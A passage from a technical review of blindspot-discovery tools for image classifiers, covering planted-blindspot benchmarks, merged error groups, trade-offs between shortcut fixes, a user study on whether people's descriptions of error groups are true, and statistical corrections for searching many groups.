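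All the tools were also worse at finding a blindspot when its definition included the position of the square in the image. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the classifier's own activations, were less sensitive to the choice of features than Domino and Barlow, which use embeddings from other networks.

Discovery rates also depend on the methods' settings. On the 20 tuning models, Spotlight's rate was 0.49 with a minimum group size of 0.005, 0.88 with 0.01 or 0.02, and 0.48 with 0.04. Domino's ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 depending on $\gamma$, the weight it gives to labels and predictions. Spotlight's two best settings had the same average rate but differed sharply in how well they found blindspots with five, six or seven feature values. If a model has one broad and one narrow blindspot, there may therefore be no single setting that finds both. Developers can't tune on known blindspots, so they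 may well end up with a setting that finds only about half of them.

COCO doesn't have labels for properties like texture, so Plumb and colleagues could only test the effects of the number and narrowness of blindspots there. When they tried to plant more blindspots in a model, narrow ones were less likely to be planted successfully. Narrow blindspots made up 54% of the successfully planted ones in models with one blindspot and 40% in models with three, so comparing these models directly would have mixed up the two effects. To separate them, they made 82 models with only broad blindspots, varying the number, and 70 models with only one blindspot, varying the narrowness. Both effects appeared again. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when the model had one broad blindspot, while PlaneSpot did better when it had several.

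### Merged blindspots

When a tool failed to cover a planted blindspot, Plumb and colleagues looked at where the blindspot's images had gone. Some were in a merged group, which consists mostly of images from two or more true blindspots, like group 2 in the giraffe example. Others were in a group with too many images from outside any blindspot. Others were in groups that did belong to the blindspot but didn't hold enough of its images. The rest weren't in any group.

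Merging accounted for 57% of the images in the blindspots PlaneSpot missed. None of the other images were in a group that belonged to the right blindspot, so when PlaneSpot misses a blindspot, it tends to miss it entirely. In the blindspots Spotlight missed, it merged 33% of the images, put 46% in groups that did belong to the blindspot, and left out 13%. A Spotlight user would often have seen part of the blindspot and might have guessed the rest. Barlow merged 39% and diluted 44%, which Plumb and colleagues take as a sign that decision trees don't suit the problem.

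A merged group is hard to interpret because nothing marks it as merged. An analyst who looks through group 2 will see dark photos and photos with fences, and may describe them as "giraffes that are hard to make out". That description covers many photos that the classifier handles well and identifies neither of the real problems. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) raises a similar concern, that a group of failures may not show whether one misleading cue caused them or several.

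The opposite can happen too. *HiBug2* defines its groups by combinations of tags, such as white color or sitting pose. When the researchers repaired the classifier on one group, it also improved on other groups that shared a tag with that group. They conclude that separate groups are not separate bugs.

### Do planted blindspots resemble natural ones?

Plumb and colleagues leave this question open, but their own attempts to plant blindspots in other ways are the best evidence on it. On 50 extra configurations, they removed all the training images in the blindspot instead of mislabelling them. This is much closer to how a blindspot might arise in practice, when a dataset happens to include no photos of some situation. The classifier still recognised the squares in all 50 cases, presumably because it had seen squares, speckles and text often enough separately. They also tried mislabelling only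 some of the images. With 30% of the labels flipped, the highest rate in Domino's benchmark, the intended blindspots appeared in 5 of 50 models. They appeared in 36 models with 50% flipped, and in all 50 only when every label was flipped.

The blindspots in SpotCheck come from a process that hardly ever occurs outside a laboratory. A careless labeller might mark a tenth of the snowy stop signs as "no stop sign", but not all of them. The blindspots are also unusually clear-cut. Accuracy drops from 99% to almost nothing at the boundary, while the racket classifier from the first section still got 41% of the photos without people right.

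Training a network to give the opposite answer for one exact combination of features could affect which tools do well. The network has to represent that combination somehow, so its activations probably keep those images apart from the rest. That would help PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which cluster the activations, and it may be why Domino's discovery rate on shapes rose from 0.64 to 0.80 when it used them instead of CLIP. Plumb and colleagues suggest the rate rose because CLIP, which was trained on images from the web, is a poor fit for drawings of shapes. Both explanations may be partly right, and the experiment can't separate them.

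On COCO, mislabelling every image in a blindspot did not always make the model learn it. Plumb and colleagues kept a model only if its recall in the test set was at least 20 points lower inside each planted blindspot than outside, and 25 of the 90 models failed this check. They kept 26 of the 30 models with one blindspot but only 19 of the 30 with three (summed from their counts). The remaining models have blindspots that are easy to learn, which favours tools that are good at finding broad blindspots. A model can also pass the check for the wrong reason. It may have low recall on elephants with people only because it misses, say, elephants with riders, and COCO has no label that would reveal this. A tool that correctly returned the elephants with riders might then get no credit.

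A newer benchmark, from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), has 130 models whose flaws didn't have to be trained in. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that checks for some attribute, and lowers the detector's score when the attribute is missing. One bird detector, for example, becomes less confident when there is no beach. This design guarantees that every model has the intended flaw, and the images are realistic. However, the flaws are even more artificial than SpotCheck's, and the benchmark tests for reliance with an AI agent that generates and edits images, so it gives no discovery rate for clustering tools.

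Benchmarks for the clustering tools have mostly kept measuring whether a tool's top images match a known blindspot. *GH-ESD* (2025), which extends blindspot discovery to models that locate objects within an image, explains that recall depends heavily on the rule for matching groups to blindspots. The giraffe example illustrates this dependence. *CB-SLICE* does report a form of recall, the share of a true blindspot that falls in its best-matching group. Unlike SpotCheck, it doesn't pool groups, so a tool that split zebras evenly into two groups would score 50%. Neither precision-at-10 nor this measure penalises groups that match no blindspot. SpotCheck is still the main source for false discovery rates measured against a complete list of the true blindspots.

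### "We found no others"

Suppose a team runs PlaneSpot on its classifier, finds one blindspot and reports that it found no others. If the classifier has three blindspots, and the tool covers each with the average probability from COCO, 0.48, it has about an 11% chance of covering all three and a 14% chance of covering none. Both figures are this report's own calculations and assume that the tool's misses are independent, which is probably not quite true because merging often causes them. Since discovery rates fall as the number of blindspots rises, 11% is probably too high.

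Methods that test a model directly, by editing images, can also miss attributes the model relies on. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues made five models that respond strongly to an object if either of two attributes is present, such as a bench that is wooden or a bench on a beach. Their agent identified both attributes in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped looking once it had found one. Redundancy can also cause a test to miss every shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on images with eight artificial cues, each of which usually agreed with the right answer. Changing one cue at a time rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that looked for changed predictions found no cues in three of five training runs. A more sensitive test, which measured the change in the network's score, found all eight.

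Sometimes the test set makes a shortcut impossible to see. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that many training photos of cartons in ImageNet carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every validation photo, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the model labelled many other objects as cartons. None of the original validation photos of cartons have the watermark, so a discovery tool could at best have reported that the model does badly on cartons, with 48% accuracy, but not why.

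Undiscovered blindspots also matter when a team fixes the ones it has found, because fixing one problem can make another worse. Li, Evtimov and colleagues showed this with UrbanCars, a set of images in which they pasted a car onto a town or country background, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The classifier had to classify the car as a city type, like a hatchback, or a country type, like a truck. In the training images, the background and the object each matched the car type 95% of the time. After ordinary training, accuracy dropped by 14.6 points when only the background was misleading and by 11.3 points when only the object was.

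They then retrained with group DRO, a method that gives extra weight to whichever labelled group the model handles worst. With labels only for the background, the accuracy drop from a misleading background shrank to 4.2 points, but the drop from a misleading object grew to 26.9. With labels only for the object, the drop from a misleading object almost disappeared, but the drop from a misleading background doubled from 15.4 to 31.4 points. Labels for both reduced both drops. A team that knew only about the backgrounds would have measured a clear improvement and shipped a model that was much worse on images with misleading objects such as cows and fire hydrants.

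Alavi offers an explanation, in a simplified linear model where each cue casts a weighted vote. For an image on which some cues mislead, the margin in favour of the right answer is

$$M = s_c + \sum_{\text{helpful cues}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading cues}} s_j$$

where $s_c$ is the weight of the object itself and $s_j$ the weight of cue $j$. Retraining that teaches the model to ignore a cue removes its vote. Take a weight of 3 for the car, 4 for the background and 2 for the nearby object (numbers invented here). If the background misleads and the object helps, the margin is $3 + 2 - 4 = 1$, and the model gets the car right. After a fix that removes the object's vote, the margin is $3 - 4 = -1$, and the model gets it wrong. The model used to get these images right by luck, with one shortcut making up for the other. Images on which both cues mislead do better after the fix, with the margin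 rising from $-3$ to $-1$.

This predicts that partial fixes never hurt the worst-off group, even when they hurt others. In Alavi's test on photos of birds, where the two cues were the background and a watermark, teaching the network to ignore the background raised accuracy on the worst-off group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on photos with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. On UrbanCars, the background-only fix also helped when both cues were misleading, shrinking the drop in accuracy from 68.5 to 56.5 points.

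The improvement HiBug2's researchers saw on neighbouring groups is consistent with this. Their groups shared tags and perhaps a cause, whereas the background and the object in UrbanCars are separate cues, so a model can rely on one in place of the other. A developer usually can't tell in advance which case applies. After retraining, the old list of blindspots no longer describes the model, so the team has to run the discovery tool again and recheck accuracy on every known group, including those it never tried to fix.

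## What people conclude from the tools' output: a study with 15 participants

SpotCheck scores a tool against a list of blindspots that researchers already know, so nobody has to interpret the groups of images the tool returns. A developer with an ordinary model has only the groups and has to describe each one in words. Johnson and colleagues studied this step by showing groups of images to 15 people and asking where the model underperformed. They then checked whether the model's accuracy was lower across all the images in the dataset that fit a person's description, not just the ones that person saw.

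Most earlier evaluations had skipped this check. Researchers who had built a tool would look at the top few images in each group, describe what they had in common, and take an easy description as evidence that the tool worked. They didn't measure whether the model did badly on other images that fit the description.

### The experiment

The classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Johnson and colleagues fine-tuned it on 15% of the photos in COCO and kept 75% as a test set, so that the tools would have plenty of images to search. They planted no blindspots because they wanted to know how people cope with errors that arise naturally.

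They picked five objects at random from those the model found in at least half of the photos that contained them: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Recall ranged from 58% for broccoli to 83% for giraffes. For each object, they took the top four groups each from Domino and PlaneSpot, both at their default settings. They also made four groups per object by drawing at random from the model's misses, to imitate a developer scrolling through unsorted errors. That gave 20 groups from each source, 60 in total.

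The participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate-level machine learning course or worked in the field. Each described 12 groups across three objects, with the groups for each object coming from a different source. Three participants described each group, for a total of 180 hypotheses. The students didn't know which source a group came from, but an attentive student could have noticed that the random groups contained only misses.

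For each object, a participant first saw 40 random photos and the model's accuracy on the whole class. The participant then went through the groups one at a time. For each group, the screen showed the 20 most typical images, with red borders around those the model got wrong, and the model's accuracy on those 20. The instructions asked the participant to describe a single concept that fitted as many of the images as possible. One student wrote "a photo of people feeding a giraffe". The participant then clicked on every image that fitted the description and rated how hard the group was to describe.

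A hypothesis counted as correct if the performance gap was more than 20 percentage points. Labelling every photo for every hypothesis would have taken too long, so Johnson and colleagues estimated the gap from samples of matching photos, which they fetched with CLIP and checked by hand. They dropped 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photos, which left 136.

### About half of the descriptions were true

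Of the 136 hypotheses, 70 were correct, or 51%.

| Source of the groups | Hypotheses correct | Standard error (points) | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant ($p = 0.0007$). PlaneSpot did not differ significantly from the random errors ($p = 0.38$) or from Domino ($p = 0.059$). Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis with other thresholds for a correct hypothesis, from 10 to 40 points. Domino beat the random errors at every threshold, but PlaneSpot did so only at 30 points. Two other ways of scoring the hypotheses considerably changed the overall share of correct ones but not the ranking of the three sources.

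The result for PlaneSpot is more inconclusive than negative. The share of correct hypotheses was about 14 points higher for PlaneSpot's groups than for random errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −7 to +34 (calculated here, treating every hypothesis as independent). PlaneSpot's groups might be no better than unsorted errors, or they might nearly double that share. Sixty hypotheses per source, some of which had to be dropped, are too few to tell.

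The 35% for random errors is also higher than one might expect. If one condition accounts for a large share of the misses, it will show up in almost any 20 of them, and a person can spot it without a tool. A tool probably adds more when a blindspot is too rare to appear several times in a random sample.

The published counts are slightly inconsistent. The appendix gives 51 scored hypotheses for random errors, 44 for PlaneSpot and 43 for Domino, which add up to 138, not 136. The counts for the two tools also don't fit their percentages, since no whole number out of 44 rounds to 49% and none out of 43 rounds to 73%. Counts of 51, 41 and 44, with 18, 20 and 32 correct, would match every percentage and the total of 70 correct. The appendix probably contains a typo, and correcting it wouldn't change any conclusion.

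If the corrected counts are right, however, the dropped hypotheses came mostly from the tools: 19 of the 60 for PlaneSpot and 16 for Domino, compared with 9 for the random errors. A hypothesis drops out when its description fits few photos, or when CLIP can't find the photos it fits. If all the dropped hypotheses were wrong, the share of correct hypotheses would be 30% for random errors, 33% for PlaneSpot and 53% for Domino, so only Domino would be clearly ahead of the random errors.

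The two tools ranked in the opposite order in the SpotCheck paper, where PlaneSpot covered more of the blindspots planted in COCO models than Domino did. The two experiments measure different things, because a tool can miss many blindspots and still return groups that people describe correctly. The scoring may also have favoured Domino slightly. Domino clustered CLIP embeddings, and CLIP also fetched the photos used to judge whether a description was correct, so those photos may have resembled Domino's groups more closely than PlaneSpot's.

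The study can't show whether a wrong hypothesis came from the tool or the participant. Johnson and colleagues took four groups per object whether or not the model had four blindspots for it, so some groups may not have matched any blindspot. Other groups may have matched a real blindspot that the participant described badly. The 73% for Domino reflects the tool, the 20-image display and these students together, and could change if any of them did.

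### Coherence did not predict correctness

Researchers had often assumed that a group in which most images fit one description points to a real failure. Johnson and colleagues tested this on the hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot, about 85 of which could be scored. They measured coherence as the number of images, out of 20, that the participant had marked as fitting the description.

There was almost no relationship between the number of images that matched a hypothesis and whether the hypothesis was correct. The rank correlation was 0.06 ($p = 0.60$), where 0 means no association and 1 means that the two always rise together. The correlation between the number of matching images and the size of the performance gap was 0.08. Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses from the two tools.

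The table above supports the same conclusion. Domino's and PlaneSpot's groups were about equally coherent, and participants found them equally easy to describe, but 73% of the hypotheses were correct for one tool and 49% for the other. A student who can fit 18 of 20 photos to "people feeding a giraffe" has learned that the photos share a theme. To tell whether the model misses most giraffes that people are feeding, the student would also need to see the other photos that fit the description. Johnson and colleagues suspect that a tool built to look for errors may leave out photos the model got right.

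A correlation of 0.06 in a sample this small doesn't prove that coherence is useless. For 85 independent hypotheses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.27. A correlation of 0.27 would be useful. It would correspond to roughly 74% of the more coherent half of the hypotheses being correct, compared with 48% of the less coherent half. The interval and both percentages are this report's own calculations.

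The 85 hypotheses also aren't independent. Each participant supplied up to eight, and up to three of those describe the same group, so their outcomes are partly linked. The standard tests Johnson and colleagues describe treat each hypothesis as a separate observation. If, say, half of the variation were shared among answers about the same group, the 85 hypotheses would carry as much information as about 54 independent ones, and the upper end of the interval would rise to 0.32. The same problem makes the $p$-values in the comparison of tools too small, although Domino's lead over random errors is large enough that it would probably remain significant after a correction.

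Two features of the design could have hidden a real relationship. First, the researchers judged each hypothesis from at most 40 photos, so some true hypotheses will have failed and some false ones passed, and such errors pull a correlation towards zero. Second, the measure of coherence depends on the participant's wording. "Broccoli on a plate" might fit all 20 images in a group, but it would also fit a large part of the class, so its performance gap could hardly be large. The instruction to cover as many images as possible encouraged such vague descriptions, which can give a group a high coherence score. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their count is only one possible measure.

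Coherence is still not a substitute for checking whether a description is true. Four in ten of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 images were false, so a developer who acted on all of them would often be fixing a problem the model didn't have.

Researchers still use coherence to evaluate tools despite this finding. Yu and colleagues, who knew of it, propose using their compactness formula to compare tools on datasets without labelled blindspots. They tested the formula by splitting a set of portraits by class label and by sex. Compactness was higher for the narrower groups, as it should be, while variance, a common alternative, sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Compactness also agreed with precision scores on benchmarks with known blindspots.

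This shows that compactness can detect a shared theme. But the classifier does badly on most of the known groups in those benchmarks, so a tool that returns a coherent set of errors has usually found one of them. With an ordinary classifier, a set of errors can share a theme even though the model does well overall on images with that theme. The agreement between compactness and precision therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary classifiers, where the measure would be most useful.

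### Three people, one group

Each of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot was described by three participants. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups, two agreed for 45%, and all three differed for 30%. After viewing one PlaneSpot group, all three participants wrote that the model struggles with broccoli on pizza. Another PlaneSpot group received three different descriptions.

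Two annotators judged whether each pair of descriptions of the same group meant the same thing. Each of the 40 groups had three descriptions, which gives 120 pairs, and at least one annotator marked 48 of them as synonymous. By this lenient count, two people who read the same group would write the same thing about 40% of the time. Both annotators marked only 26 pairs, or 22%, as synonymous. By that stricter count, all three readers agreed on at most 8 of the 40 groups, and wrote three different things for at least 14 (calculated from the annotators' counts).

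The rule exaggerates the disagreement in another respect. Two descriptions counted as synonymous only if every image that fits one also fits the other. For example, the annotators' instructions say that "a photo of children eating broccoli" and "photos of broccoli and small children" are not synonyms, because a child may be standing next to broccoli without eating it. So two participants who noticed the same thing could count as disagreeing because one phrased it more broadly.

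Different descriptions of one group can also both be true. For example, "rackets without people" and "rackets indoors" may both be correct, since many of the photos fit both. Johnson and colleagues do not report whether hypotheses that all three participants shared were correct more often than the others. That comparison would have shown whether a second reader's agreement is evidence that a description is true.

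Part of the disagreement may come from the instruction to name a single concept. In a pilot study, Johnson and colleagues let people describe the failures freely, and many wrote descriptions that joined two concepts, such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". They then changed the instructions, because the tools' designers assume that each group of images corresponds to one failure. Under the final instructions, if 5 images showed rackets with people and 15 showed rackets with dogs, participants were supposed to write "tennis rackets with dogs".

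The pilot answers may have been more accurate. In the SpotCheck experiments, PlaneSpot often merged two blindspots into one group. Someone who may name only one concept for a merged group has to leave out one of the blindspots, and two people may well leave out different ones. We can't tell how many of the 40 groups were merged, because the model's true blindspots are unknown. The study therefore can't distinguish people who disagree about what unites the images from people who describe different parts of a mixed group.

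Johnson and colleagues see a possible benefit in disagreement, because a team could discuss several hypotheses for each group. If each reader were right 61% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one of three had a correct hypothesis would be 94% (calculated here). The real figure is surely lower, since all three look at the same 20 images and a misleading selection could lead them to the same mistake. The team would still need to find out which hypothesis is true.

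### Answers the study did not report

For each group, participants also estimated the model's accuracy on images matching the description and rated their confidence in that estimate, but the published results don't include these answers. They would have helped in judging how the tools mislead people. A participant who sees 30% accuracy on 20 images and estimates 30% has treated the sample as representative, while one who estimates 60% has allowed for how the tool selected the images. The confidence ratings would have shown whether people have any sense of which of their hypotheses are false.

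Some comments suggest that participants noticed they had too little evidence. Several wanted to see the model's performance on more than 20 images, and one wanted to fetch other photos from the dataset to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was".

The participants were students looking at photos of everyday objects. COCO's creators chose object types that a four-year-old would recognise, so the students needed no special knowledge to understand the images. Johnson and colleagues point out that clinicians or content moderators, who know their data much better, might read the groups differently. It isn't obvious that they would do better, because experts are more likely to recognise the feature that matters but also have stronger expectations about what will go wrong.

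### The earlier Barlow study

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) describes the closest predecessor to this experiment. Singla, Nushi and colleagues, who developed Barlow, interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft for an hour each. Johnson and colleagues call the interviewees industry data scientists, though only three had that role. The others were engineers, researchers and applied scientists.

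One of the features Barlow uses to sort photos of purses seems to respond to buckles. On ImageNet's training photos, a standard ResNet-50 misclassified 31% of all purses and 42% of those with a low value on this feature. Barlow shows people what a feature responds to by displaying the images that activate it most, heatmaps of the relevant regions, and versions of the images altered to make the feature stronger.

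Each practitioner examined two sets of ImageNet images and imagined being on a team about to deploy the classifier. To help people get started, the researchers chose the first set from five whose features crowd workers had found easy to describe. They drew the second at random. They asked what each set's feature was, whether the classifier should rely on it, and what the practitioner would do about the errors. All 14 could describe the features in at least one set, and 10 could do so in both. Some of the other four had trouble because a feature covered more than one concept, such as sky and wires.

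The practitioners were enthusiastic and suggested many fixes, most often collecting more data. One wanted to check whether most tiger cats in the training data had a green background and, if so, add more varied photos. Another concluded that a feature detected hair and should not be used to recognise seat belts.

Singla and colleagues did not check whether any of these statements were true. The group's error rate was not in doubt, because Barlow computes it over every image in the class on one side of a threshold, which is an advantage over a display of 20 selected images. But they did not test whether the words correctly described the feature. If the purse feature responds to something that often accompanies buckles, such as a shiny clasp, then "purses without buckles" may not be the group with the higher error rate.

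The practitioners also went beyond accuracy and judged which features the classifier should be using. That is a claim about causes, but the images could only show a correlation. The tiger cat comment stands out because the speaker proposed checking something before acting.

Several of Barlow's own examples would fail the 20-point rule even if people described them perfectly. Singla and colleagues list 11 failures of the standard ResNet-50 found by grouping images by their correct label. Only the failures for tiger cats, hogs, pitchers and monasteries have an error rate more than 20 points above the class average. The difference for purses is 11 points, which can still be worth knowing about, but any share of correct hypotheses reported for Barlow would have depended heavily on the threshold.

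An earlier study by Singla and colleagues hinted at the disagreement that Johnson and colleagues later measured. They collected 5,971 descriptions of 1,200 feature displays from 312 crowd workers, usually five workers per display. For more than 800 of the features, the average ratings for ease and confidence were above the middle of a five-point scale. Yet confident workers often described different things. Workers found one display related to scuba divers easy to describe, but their short descriptions included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like". Workers agreed more when the images contained few objects and those objects stood out. In the later study, ease of description did not guarantee a true hypothesis either.

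### What later user studies measured

No user study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have repeated the check by Johnson and colleagues on whether people's descriptions are true. Other studies measure different things. In the *HiBug2* study, four practitioners compared the tool with its predecessor on photos of bears, and all preferred the newer one. *VLSlice* (2023) reports an experiment in which 22 people built groups of images with one of two interfaces. Those with the new interface collected more images in more coherent groups, but coherence did not predict correctness in the study by Johnson and colleagues. In the *Divisi* (2025) study, data scientists thought aloud while exploring subgroups, which shows what insights people believe they have gained.

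The most informative recent work on how people use such groups is *VibE* (Yuan, Walker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first interviewed seven engineers who develop computer vision models at a technology company. The engineers formed hypotheses about the causes of errors but seldom tested them, partly because testing was laborious, and often went straight to changing the model, the data or the metric. One engineer described spending one to two hours picking out images with particular facial features by hand. Another looked at burger photos on which a food detector did badly and found other dishes in the background of all of them, but he couldn't tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the errors.

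These habits make the results of Johnson and colleagues more worrying. If working engineers' hypotheses are false as often as the students' were, some of the data they request from other teams will address failures that don't exist. The engineers find out whether a change improved the model only after they have paid for the data.

Yuan and colleagues then built a tool that clusters images by their CLIP embeddings, has a language model summarise each cluster, and lets the user type a phrase to fetch matching images from the whole dataset. Six engineers tried it, two on each of three models. Five of the six formed hypotheses from the automatic summaries. All six said they felt confident using the tool, but the researchers didn't score their conclusions.

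Two engineers who examined the same model, which generates views of an object from new angles, came to different conclusions. One noticed that the model did badly on containers and searched for "plant container with hole". The search returned 22 objects, seven of them in the cluster of containers the engineer was examining. The average error of the 22 objects was significantly higher than the dataset's, which is evidence that the model has trouble with such objects in general. The engineer then removed those seven from the cluster. The remaining objects no longer had a significantly higher error than the dataset, so the engineer concluded that the holes could explain the cluster's errors. This is weaker evidence, because removing the objects with the highest errors lowers the average of any cluster, whatever the objects have in common, and a smaller cluster is also less likely to show a significant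 difference.

The other engineer had more experience with the model and the dataset. This engineer noticed a toy car photographed from below, knew that the model works best on images taken from certain angles, and attributed the errors to the viewpoint. Both explanations could be right for different objects. The case shows how prior knowledge shapes what an expert sees in the same images, but a comparison of two people can't show whose explanation was closer to the truth.

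The two engineers who examined an object detector did agree. In its worst cluster of COCO images, 77 of 109 showed fruit in markets, and both engineers recognised that the ground-truth labels there were inconsistent. Some photos had a box around each banana, and others had one box around a whole pile. Someone who only described the images would have reported that the detector fails on fruit in markets, and might have asked for more photos of fruit.

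Searching the dataset for a phrase gives people the kind of evidence the students had asked for. Experts who tested *VISLIX* (2025), a similar tool, on a car detector all recognised that one group consisted mainly of errors at airports. One noticed snow in some of the images and fetched other snowy photos to see whether snow made detection worse. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites the user study by Johnson and colleagues to support using discovery tools to generate hypotheses and a separate method to test each one by collecting all the examples that fit its description.

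## Why a group full of errors can mislead: selection and false alarms

Suppose a classifier finds the zebra in 90% of photos that show zebras with people. A discovery tool searches the test set and returns the other 10% as a group. Because the classifier got every photo in the group wrong, an analyst concludes that its accuracy on zebras with people is 0%. Plumb and colleagues use this example to explain why a group's error rate may be a poor guide to the error rate on similar images. The tool picked these photos because the classifier got them wrong. If the classifier also finds 90% of the zebras photographed without people, there is no blindspot.

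The analyst is right that the classifier fails on these particular photos, but wrong to generalize to the dataset. The group fits its description perfectly, which may help explain why coherence did not predict correctness in the study with 15 participants. A significance test on the same photos would make the mistake more convincing. If the group holds 20 photos, the chance that 20 random photos of zebras with people would all be errors is $0.1^{20}$, which would look like overwhelming evidence of a failure. But that calculation is valid only for photos drawn at random, and the classifier would get about 18 right in a fresh random sample of 20.

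### Searching many groups

Selection can mislead even when the errors play no part in forming the groups. Take a classifier that is right 80% of the time on every kind of image, so that it has no blindspots, and draw 100 separate groups of 20 images at random. A group with 11 or fewer correct answers is more than 20 percentage points below the overall accuracy, which was the margin Johnson and colleagues used. For a single group, the chance of this (calculated here, like the other sums without a named source below) is

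$$P(X \le 11) = \sum_{k=0}^{11} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.8^{k}\, 0.2^{20-k} \approx 0.01$$

and the chance that it happens in at least one of the 100 groups is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

An analyst who looks only at the worst group will therefore see what looks like a serious blindspot more often than not. On 20 new images of the same kind, the classifier would get 16 right on average, and the chance of it getting 11 or fewer right would again be 1%.

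The risk of a false alarm depends on how many groups somebody considered, which can be much larger than the number shown. Domino, for example, shows only the worst of its 25 groups, and every rerun with a different $\gamma$ is another opportunity for a false alarm. With 1,000 random groups, the probability that at least one has 10 or fewer correct answers is over 90%.

### Separate images for proposing and testing

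The most direct remedy is to look for failures in one set of images and measure them in another. This follows from Yu and colleagues' definition of a blindspot, which uses the group's error rate across the whole population the images come from. They also expect a tool to produce a rule for deciding whether any given image belongs to the group, and that rule can be applied to images the tool has never seen.

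However, the rule must not depend on the classifier's answer. Domino's likelihood includes the prediction, and PlaneSpot's clusters depend partly on the classifier's confidence. Sorting the second set of images with either full fitted model would tend to group the new errors together, so the second set would seem to confirm the first. The rule in Yu and colleagues' definition uses only the image and its correct label. A description in words also avoids the problem, as long as whoever applies it doesn't know which images the classifier got wrong.

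Splitting the images leaves fewer for each step, which hurts most when the suspected blindspot is rare. It also doesn't remove the problem of testing many hypotheses. If an analyst tests 100 false hypotheses on the second set, using 20 images for each, the chance that at least one looks like a serious blindspot is again about 63%. The second set also stops being separate once somebody uses its results to reword a hypothesis and tests the new wording on the same images.

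### Correcting for the number of hypotheses

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018), which describes Slice Finder, quantifies the usual warning about running many tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%$ for eight independent tests and over 99% for 100.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 hypotheses, each has to pass at 0.05%. In the example above, a group of 20 would then need 8 or fewer correct answers instead of 11. That stops most false alarms, but it also stops most real ones: a group on which the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, a gap of 25 points, would pass only about 13% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the $L$ $p$-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank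 $r$ at which

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{q\,r}{L}$$

and accepts the first $r$ hypotheses. It limits the false discovery rate, which in statistics means the share of accepted hypotheses that are false, averaged over many repetitions. With $q = 0.1$, about one in ten may be false. SpotCheck's rate of the same name is a measured share, not a guarantee.

Both corrections need the total number of tests in advance, and someone exploring a model's errors rarely knows how many they will run. Slice Finder instead uses alpha-investing, which starts with a small budget of allowed error, uses some of it on every test, and gains some back with every discovery. As *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) explains, this controls a modified false discovery rate, the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. Slice Finder uses its whole budget on each test, which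 works well if the real failures come early. It therefore puts broad groups first, then large ones, then those with large effects.

Slice Finder, which works on tables, compares the model's loss on a group of rows with its loss on the rest. It reports the group only if the difference is statistically significant and large relative to the spread of individual losses. Chung and colleagues skipped the significance test in most of their experiments for simplicity, and the results show why it is needed. Two of the top five groups that their decision-tree search found in census data held only 7 and 5 people, and the group of 5 had the largest effect.

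The full Slice Finder procedure tests only the groups whose effect is already large in the same data, so its error budget doesn't account for the many groups it examined and dropped. The guarantees are also weaker for overlapping groups, such as married people and husbands. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) proves that such rules control the ordinary false discovery rate if the $p$-values of the true null hypotheses are independent of the others, but requires further conditions when they are not.

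Newer image tools test their hypotheses, but the tests don't always account for selection. In *GH-ESD*, a model that handles images and text scores how well each image region fits a hypothesis, and the hypothesis is kept if errors become more common as the score rises. The main test slides a window along the sorted scores, fits a line in each window, and keeps the steepest slope. Some windows may hold only a handful of regions, so the steepest of many slopes can easily be due to chance. The alternative test requires a strong rank correlation with $p < 0.05$, a threshold applied to each hypothesis separately.

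### Bounds that hold for every group at once

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) compute a margin of error for each group that is wide enough for all the margins to hold at once. An analyst can therefore look at every group, pick the worst, and still trust its margin.

Let $\epsilon(G)$ be the true error rate in group $G$ minus the classifier's overall error rate, and $\hat\epsilon(G)$ the same difference in the audit data. The lower bound is

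$$\epsilon_{lb}(G) = \hat\epsilon(G) - t^{*}\,\frac{\hat s(G)}{\mathbb{P}_n(G)^2}$$

where $\mathbb{P}_n(G)$ is the group's share of the data and $\hat s(G)$ a scaling factor. To find $t^{*}$, the method draws a new dataset of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, and measures how far each group's difference rises above its original value, scaled for the group's size. It records only the largest rise among all the groups. After many repetitions, $t^{*}$ is the value that the largest rise exceeds only 5% of the time. Without the scaling factor, the bounds for small groups were too wide to be useful. With it, the margin for groups above a chosen minimum size shrinks with the square root of the group's size, as an ordinary margin of error does.

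The guarantee is approximate in small samples and holds for infinitely many groups, as long as the collection isn't too flexible. Collections of intervals or rectangles meet this condition, but the collection of all possible sets of images doesn't, because it always includes the set of all the errors.

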